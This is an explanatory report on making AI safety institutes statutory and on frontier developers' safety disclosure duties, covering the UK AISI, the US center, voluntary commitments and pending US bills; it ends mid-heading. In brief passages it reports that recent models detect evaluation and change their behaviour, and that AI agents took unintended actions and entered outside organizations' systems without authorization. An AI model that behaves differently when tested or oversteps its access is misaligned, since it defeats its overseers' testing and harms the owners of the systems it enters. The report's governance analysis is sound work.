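# Putting AI safety institutes and frontier developers' safety disclosure into law

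## What AI safety institutes do, and what a law could add

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and several other countries soon set up their own. A minister or president created most of these institutes without legislation, and the institutes get access to the newest models before release only because the companies that build them agree to it. Two proposals would change this. One would write the institute into law, with or without powers over companies. The other would require companies to disclose their safety practices, test results and incidents in which their systems go wrong.

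These laws concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each law defines differently which developers it covers. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives put forward in June 2026, would apply to "large" frontier developers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that these are developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

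### Origins

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Representatives of more than 25 territories, including China, the European Union and the United States, signed a declaration on making frontier AI safe, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024). The British AI Safety Institute followed directly from the summit. It grew out of a government taskforce that had been working since April 2023, and became the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The American institute also dates from 2023, according to MeriTalk, and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

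Both bodies have since changed their names, and none of the changes needed a vote in Parliament or Congress. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials, AISI. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned his department's institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop described a move away from the word "safety" but judged that the main role was more or less the same. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order's uneven results. That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Because the US body has had three names in three years, "the US center" is the simplest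 label for it.

### What an institute does

AI safety institutes mainly test models. Researchers give a model increasingly difficult tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record which ones it completes. They also try to write prompts that get past the model's safeguards. The OECD notes that AISI runs these tests before and after release on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others.

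Institutes use the results to advise ministers. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That pace amounts to more than a fivefold increase in a year, and the most recent models were substantially above the trend. Governments can use such findings to judge how quickly they must strengthen their own defenses. Institutes also publish their methods and testing software so that companies and other governments can run the same tests.

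The US center has tasks similar to AISI's and some that AISI lacks. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of rival countries, looks for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. An institute's mission therefore depends a good deal on the government that runs it.

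How much an institute needs a company's consent depends on the model. In 2026 the US center assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download and test it without asking. Once a closed model is on sale, an institute can buy access like any other customer, but customers usually cannot test the model with its safeguards switched off. An institute needs the company's consent for pre-release access, which means testing a model before the public can use it. It also needs consent for any view of internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model, which may start long before the model is released or involve a model that is never released.

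AISI is not a regulator and has no legal powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls its work "invaluable" but finds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee also lists the absence of any power to restrict or halt deployment among the gaps in British law. That absence is reflected in the government's own language. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) carried Narayan's appeal to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

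If an institute exists only because a minister created it, a minister can also take away its budget, staff or purpose. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a director of the US center resigned after three months, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to move three senior officials out of the center.

### Two proposals that debates run together

The first proposal is to codify the institute, which means making the existing body a statutory body, one whose existence, functions or powers rest on an act of the legislature. The law could do little more than give the institute a name, a list of tasks and a line in the budget, or it could give it the right to enter a company and test what the company has built.

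The second proposal places duties on developers and does not change the institute. The law could require a developer to publish its safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. It could require a system card, a report released with a model that describes the model's test results and safeguards. Or it could require incident reports, which notify an authority when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has got around the limits set on it.

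A legislature can adopt either proposal without the other, and there are examples of all four combinations.

| | Developers have no duty in law to disclose | Developers have a duty in law to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| **No testing institute with a basis or powers in law** | United Kingdom, December 2026 | California |
| **Testing institute with a basis or powers in law** | US House bill to codify the center (not yet law) | European Union |

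Britain's place in the table may change. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with detailed rules to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as letting ministers inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and sanction those that refuse. The bill could cover developers indirectly, as critical suppliers, if an energy company or a data center relies on their models. It has not yet passed, and is due to return to the House of Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

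The June 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) contains no rules for companies. The bill would place a center inside NIST and have its director set up a process for "voluntary agreements" with developers. It would give the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, and it would leave all existing reporting requirements unchanged. It would also protect developers by barring federal, state, local and tribal governments from using what a developer shares with the center to regulate the related activity. The House science committee advanced the bill on 25 June, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

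California does the reverse: its 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't set up a body to test models. Congress could override that law with a federal one, which is called preemption. The European Union's AI Act both places duties on the makers of the most capable models and lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand information and evaluate the models itself.

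Part of the confusion comes from politicians who support several of these things at once. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the lead sponsor of the bill that would only codify the center. He also worked on the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would codify the center, make large developers publish frameworks and risk reports, and have the center license private auditors to check that the developers comply. Such auditors are one kind of independent evaluator, an organization outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices. "The bill to codify the center" could therefore refer to either text, but only the second would give developers new duties.

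The Commons committee's list of ten gaps in British law is also a mixture. Statutory access to models and the power to halt deployment would be powers for a public body, while incident reporting and safety evidence before release would be duties on developers. Neither proposal covers definitions of acceptable risk or liability for harm.

The two proposals also produce different information. A duty to disclose requires a company to publish what it found in its own tests, in its own words. An institute's tests are independent of the company, but the public may never see the results. Under the House bill, the director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, and would need a developer's consent to publish anything that developer had supplied.

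### The ladder of obligation

"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are too coarse for comparing these arrangements. There are at least five degrees of obligation, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A public promise. The company publishes a voluntary commitment, which no law obliged it to make and no law obliges it to keep. If it breaks the promise, the cost is to its reputation.
2. A signed testing agreement. The company and an institute settle in writing what the institute may test and who may see the results. The company remains free not to sign.
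3. A duty to publish. The law requires a safety framework, a system card or some other report. The company still designs and runs the tests.
4. A duty to give access. A public body, or an evaluator it approves, can examine the model whether or not the company likes it.
5. A power to order changes or stop a release. The final decision no longer rests with the company alone.

The step from the third degree, a duty to publish, to the fourth, a right of access, matters because it lets an authority make its own measurements. Under a duty to publish alone, the authority can punish a company for a missing or false report but must mostly rely on the company's measurements. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability with three conditions: outsiders must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification for it, and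 that body must be able to impose consequences. Publication at least partly meets the first condition. Only the fifth degree attaches a consequence to the release decision itself.

A statute does not by itself move anyone up the ladder. The House bill would give the US center a firm legal basis, but it would leave developers at the second degree, where they already are, because it doesn't compel them to do anything. Britain is also at the second degree, without a statute. A reader who wants to know what a bill would change for a company should check what it requires the company to do.

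### The case for legislation and the case against

Supporters of legislation point out that a developer knows more about its models than any outsider does and earns nothing from a model it holds back. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks, and AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists for that reason. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took consequential actions that their operators had not intended, and OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported such incidents. Voluntary reporting therefore works some of the time, but nobody outside a company can count the incidents it did not report. For the supporters' argument to succeed, there must be evidence that the gaps are real and that law closes them. The relevant questions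 are whether developers have broken their promises or refused an institute a model it asked to test, whether legal duties have led to any disclosure that promises had not, and whether any institute has lost access, staff or independence because it lacked a statute.

Opponents answer that a country that compels developers could lose the cooperation it now has. The firms that develop most of the leading models are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and Smith argues that a country so dependent on foreign models should not give their makers a reason to stay away. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI in which developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain at least the 7%, which weakens the figures as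 evidence against such a law. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior, which would make a legal right to test, or to read a company's test results, less useful than legislators suppose. These objections depend on whether duties have in fact delayed releases or driven developers away, whether companies share less with a tester that can punish them, and whether the tests are good enough yet to base a law on.

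## Voluntary commitments and how well companies have kept them

Governments obtained promises from frontier developers before passing laws to bind them. Three sets of promises matter most: the commitments that companies began giving the White House in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments they made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. All three are public promises, the weakest of the five degrees of obligation. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and concludes that such promises are the one actually in use for the most capable systems and the weakest in design. If companies have kept these promises anyway, a legal duty to disclose would add little.

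### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House recruited signatories in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The 16 companies made eight commitments. They promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments concerned public trust: marking AI-made audio and images, publishing reports on what models can and cannot do, researching harms to society, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

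The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under a literal reading, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had no commitments to keep. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The commitments had no deadlines, though the White House announced that the companies had chosen to act "immediately". The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and a company that broke its commitments faced no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue an American company that deceives consumers about its practices, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise as vague as "protecting children".

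### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. Public reporting, for example, became seven indicators, including whether the company reports its model's limitations and whether it reports safety evaluations. They searched each company's blog posts, technical papers, system cards and policies for evidence dated up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

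OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. IBM scored 53%, and Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each. Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored between 37% and 47%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The average was 53%.

The commitments differed as much as the companies did:

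| Commitment | Average score | Companies with 100% | Companies with 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
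| Security of model weights | 23% | 1 | 10 |

The average for weight security in the last row is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has 0% in one place and 100% in the other. Weight security has the lowest average of the commitments either way.

The top row overstates the companies' performance. Eight of them made no audio or image models, so they automatically received all four points for marking such content, which are worth 13 percentage points on the overall score. Every company also received a point for belonging to an AI safety forum, because all 16 had joined a consortium set up by the US center's parent agency.

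A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves. Seven of the eight commitments included no promise to publish anything. A developer might protect its model weights well and choose not to explain how. Anthropic's score of zero for work on society's greatest challenges may reflect a lack of documentation more than a lack of work.

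Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Because the study did not use leaks or press reports, a company that described a good policy got the point whether or not its staff followed it. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although its encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

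Silence is most informative about the commitment to public reporting, because companies had promised to publish. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. The other 11 did not necessarily break the commitment, since it exempted results that it would be irresponsible to disclose and may not have covered some of the models. But the pattern is close to what one would expect if companies disclose what helps them.

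The study cannot show that the promises changed anyone's behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, were the six highest scorers. These companies have the most advanced models and the most safety staff, and they might have done the same things without signing.

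The ambiguous wording of the commitments was also a problem. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 pairs, and the team traced much of that disagreement to the wording. If two researchers with a written rubric can't agree on whether a company has kept a promise, the company can always claim that it has. Some companies supported that claim with weak evidence. Salesforce, for example, cited its program of rewards for reporting security flaws but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

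Later measurements are less direct. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard that shares some of its researchers with the study, rates how much developers disclose about their models, not whether they keep particular promises. Its average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition used different indicators and added companies. Still, the scores give no sign that disclosure was improving on its own.

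### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, which followed the one at Bletchley Park. Nine had already made the White House commitments: the original seven companies from July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

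The Seoul text was more precise than the White House one. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

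This promise was easier to test than most of those made in 2023, because anyone can check whether a document exists on a given date. Companies faced no penalty for breaking it, however, and each set its own thresholds. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 eventual signatories had published frameworks.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It covered unspecified future models and not the ones xAI was already selling, and the company promised a revised version within three months. That date passed in May 2025 without one, and xAI published its framework in August.

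Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later. The company said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model. The two sides disagreed about what counts as a release, which a statute would have to define even though a voluntary commitment need not.

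Other companies have also changed their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It had promised to hold back a more dangerous model until suitable safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did. It said that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited this decision.

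It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's change breaks the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the threshold, because a company that writes its own threshold can remain in compliance by rewriting it. Anthropic had made one of the strongest promises, and its reasoning is a serious argument against relying on them. A burdensome promise is hardest to keep when competitors have not made it. A legal rule weakens that excuse by binding competitors too, but doesn't remove it, because no single country's rule binds them all.

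### The White House Accord of 2026

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of promises, did not sign this one. The accord is one page long, with a second page for signatures.

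Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend) during training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
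2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems that come to light.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also ensures that the company fixes the problems.

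The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to codify the measures in laws or regulations, but the companies committed to the measures regardless.

This is a sensible description of how a company might organize its safety work. Banks and other regulated firms have similar lines of control, whereas the 2023 commitments didn't mention boards or audits of a company's internal controls. It is harder for a chief executive to keep information from a board committee when auditors report to it directly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's reporting line to the board is meant to address that kind of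 failure, but it will help only if the board acts on what it hears.

As a commitment to the public, the accord is weaker than its predecessors. It states that the companies "should" establish the four layers, which reads like a recommendation even though they also committed to doing so. It sets no penalty, names no enforcer and does not require the audits to be published. The 2023 commitments included public reports on safety evaluations, and the Seoul commitments included publishing a framework by a set date. Under the accord's four layers, the reports go to the company's own board, and neither AISI, the US center nor any other government body has a role in testing.

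The outside audit is also narrower than its name suggests. As worded in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the company's control and monitoring systems are "operating as intended", so a company with modest intentions for those systems could pass. The auditor would also need a standard to judge by, and the signatories are to write the standards themselves at their regular meetings. Three months before the signing, *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) criticized how AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards against which others measure their systems.

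Auditors themselves have complained about the audit layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that credible rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that audit technology companies and could gain from such rules. Their objection is still fair, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor, and doesn't have to show anyone the report, has little reason to choose a strict auditor.

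The politicians and executives involved described the accord very differently. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Within days Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and to include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The accord itself does not assign any official to check whether the companies keep their commitments.

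In early December 2026 the accord was just over two months old, too new to judge. Researchers who tried to score it as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments would also have to rely on what the companies chose to release, which is a bigger obstacle. An outsider could probably confirm that a board committee exists, and perhaps that an auditor has been at work, but not what the auditor found.

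### The case for voluntary arrangements

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point first to speed that no legislature could have matched. The White House had signed up seven companies by July 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and 15 by September. In 2026 the accord came within weeks of a summer of incidents, while the June House bill to codify the US center was still not law in December. But companies were slower to carry out their commitments than to sign them. More than 15 months after the September round, they could document about half of what they had promised, and xAI took 15 months after Seoul to publish a framework. A promise gives a government something to announce quickly, which can be useful if the government then follows up, but in 2023 the US government created no mechanism for doing so.

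Flexibility is a better argument for voluntary commitments, because the science of testing models is young and a statute can lock in a poor method for years. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and aim at something other than minimizing their legal risk. Companies have used this freedom to rewrite their frameworks as they learned more, but also to loosen them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds of revision apart unless the company explains its changes, which both of these companies did.

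Much of the vagueness in the promises was avoidable, even though the science was young. A commitment can leave the choice of test open and still specify what evidence would show that the company has run one. Wang and colleagues recommend this, along with commitments that vary by line of business and a public progress report, for instance six months after signing. Anthropic already kept a web page that matched each of its commitments to what it had done. The page took little effort, and other signatories could have done the same without waiting for a law.

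One argument for voluntary commitments is that companies tell a government more when it can't punish them for what they reveal. Events in 2026 give this some support. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own, all of them embarrassing. But by the end of 2024, only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, could show that they shared non-public information with the US government, and both did so under written testing agreements with the US center. Others may have shared information quietly. Still, agreements that spelled out who would get access to what seem to have produced more sharing than a general promise did.

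Comparing companies under voluntary arrangements with companies under a legal duty would settle the matter, but in 2025 Wang and colleagues judged that there was little evidence yet on the strengths and weaknesses of either approach. Candor under voluntary arrangements could in any case come from a few unusually open companies, while the companies a government most needs to hear from may never volunteer anything.

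Voluntary commitments have worked best at reaching companies across borders. The Seoul signatories included companies from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada, and no national legislature could have bound them all. Some kept their promises, including G42 of Abu Dhabi and Naver of South Korea, which were among the 12 companies that METR counted. In November 2026 a group of governments restated the reason for wanting such reach. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The 2026 accord lacks this advantage because all six of its companies are American, and Congress could regulate all of them.

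This record makes a reasonable case for voluntary promises as a first step, but a poor one for relying on them alone. The companies' own statements support this view. The 2023 signatories said their commitments would last until regulation arrived, and the accord mentions future legislation. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework in June 2026, almost four months before it signed the accord. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the proposal's core as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws, some of which turn earlier promises into legal duties.

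Outside critics are less patient with voluntary commitments. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* argues that soft law, meaning commitments and guidance that nobody can enforce, was never supposed to be permanent, and warns of a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that self-regulation under the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Neither paper shows which duties would be worth enforcing. Based on the evidence from 2023 and 2024, the most obvious candidates are publishing safety evaluations, which only five of 16 companies did, and publishing a framework by a fixed date, which several signatories had voluntarily promised but failed to do.

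## Making an institute permanent: budget, leadership and independence

A legal duty to publish safety evaluations would help most if the government employed people who could tell a good evaluation from a poor one. In the United States, those people work for a center that the Commerce Department created by its own decision and can change the same way. During 2026, the center lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports. Two bills before Congress would write the center into law, and comparing their clauses with its recent history suggests what a statute can protect.

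### What a founding statute settles

A founding statute removes a minister's power to abolish the body. The act also lists the body's functions, specifies who appoints its head and usually requires regular reports to the legislature. Some acts give the head a fixed term or limit the grounds for dismissal. Most American acts also authorize a sum of money.

A statute cannot make a government choose a good director, request an adequate budget or pay attention to an institute's results. A president who dislikes a statutory body can leave its top post empty and lend its staff to other offices while the body still legally exists. Codifying an institute therefore protects it better against abolition than against neglect. The US center has not been abolished, but it has had vacancies, a small budget and doubts about its independence.

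### Authorizing money and appropriating it

Congress funds most agencies in two steps. First, an authorizing act sets up a program and states how much Congress may spend on it. The committee that knows the subject writes this act, which in the House is the science committee for the center. Second, an appropriations act lets the agency draw money from the Treasury. A different committee writes that act, normally every year. If Congress authorizes $20 million, the agency gets nothing until the appropriators act, and they may provide less or nothing.

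Appropriators can also fund a body that no authorizing act has set up, as they did with the center. Its money for fiscal 2026 came through the Commerce spending act, which passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The act's explanatory statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than" $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST, the center's parent agency, but only "up to" $10 million to the center. NIST could therefore have given the center much less than $10 million and still have followed the statement. Even the full $10 million is about half of one percent of NIST's $1.85 billion.

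Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but by early December neither chamber's Commerce spending bill had become law. The U.S. House Appropriations Committee had reported its bill in May. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government was running on a stopgap measure that expires on 11 December. Stopgaps generally hold programs at the previous year's funding level.

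An authorization is still worth having, because it gives appropriators a target and because House rules let members object to spending that no law has authorized. But the target can become a ceiling in later negotiations.

### The US center since 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025. Stanciuc (2026) calls the change more than cosmetic in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, although FedScoop had described the center's main role as much the same.

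The leadership began to change quickly in April 2026, when the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A Ukrainian article, Сизов (2026), *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, names the director as Collin Burns. It cites anonymous sources in The Washington Post who said officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a fight with the administration. This explanation is second-hand, but if it is right, Burns was not dismissed for his performance.

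His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the center gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November Raman was still doing both jobs.

The center also seems to have played little part in the government's biggest AI decisions that summer. In June the Commerce Department, to which the center belongs, issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Lutnick lifted the restriction at the end of the month, saying he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate the repair of security flaws. The announcement named several federal bodies, including the Commerce Department,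 but not the center. Сизов notes that the center did not play a central role in either case, even though its main task is judging the risks of models.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. In November, ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The officials' account fits an earlier Reuters report of a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

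### Closeness to the White House

According to ABC News, some people think the new arrangement could help the center, because working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. The events of June and July partly support this, since Lutnick and the White House made the important decisions. A center that neither of them consults has little effect on policy, even if its technical work is excellent. The president also proposes the yearly budget, so a center with allies in the White House is more likely to be included in it. But Congress decides on the funding, and by November the arrangement was too recent to have produced any.

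Critics worry that the administration could politicize decisions that affect cybersecurity and protection against bioweapons. They also fear that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" shaping policy.

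Advising a president does not in itself threaten honest testing, and AISI advises British ministers directly. The risk depends largely on whether testers can publish findings that politicians would rather keep private. If the center published its evaluations regularly, outsiders could compare them with independent tests and notice if the findings became suspiciously mild. It has stopped publishing them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the White House has influenced its work. The center stopped before the reported change in supervision, so the change did not obviously cause it to stop, but the two together mean that outsiders must take the center's independence on trust.

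### The two bills to codify the center

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, on 26 February. The House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, or H.R. 9363, followed on 18 June. Both would put the center inside NIST and neither would give it power over companies, but they differ on most other points.

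| | Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | AI Security and Innovation Act (House, June text) |
|---|---|---|
| Name in law | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Main purpose | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Measure AI risks, including risks to national and economic security, and maintain US leadership |
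| Head of the center | No rule on appointment | Commerce Secretary appoints; no fixed term |
| Publishing evaluations | No duty | Director may publish |
| Yearly report to Congress | What members of an advisory consortium contributed | Budget, goals, staffing gaps and new AI capabilities |
| Authorized money | No sum for the center | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 |
| Experts outside normal hiring rules | Raises the limit for all of NIST from 15 to 30 | Up to 15 for the center |
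| Expiry | None for the center | Five years after enactment |

The Senate bill treats the center mainly as a standards body. The center's 17 functions include work on methods for labeling AI-made content, a list of occupations that deserve priority in training, and ways to use AI against fraud. The center could assess AI systems, but only with public information or what companies volunteer. NIST and the Energy Department would jointly run a separate program for voluntary testing of large models, which would end after seven years. In the press release *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the sponsors argue for the bill mostly on grounds of American leadership and competitiveness.

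The House bill is closer to the center's present work. The director would sign testing agreements with developers, run classified and unclassified evaluations, and compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary study whether the center should become its own agency, and what further authority and money it would need.

Neither bill has reached a vote of its full chamber. The House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June, and AIP lists no later action. PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* still listed the Senate bill as "Introduced" in September, more than six months after its introduction. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier version of the Senate bill cleared committee by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk,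 but it lapsed and its supporters had to start again. Representative Jay Obernolte, the House bill's lead sponsor, could also pursue the same goal through the Great American AI Act, which has a larger budget for the center but was still a discussion draft in June.

### Which troubles the bills would have prevented

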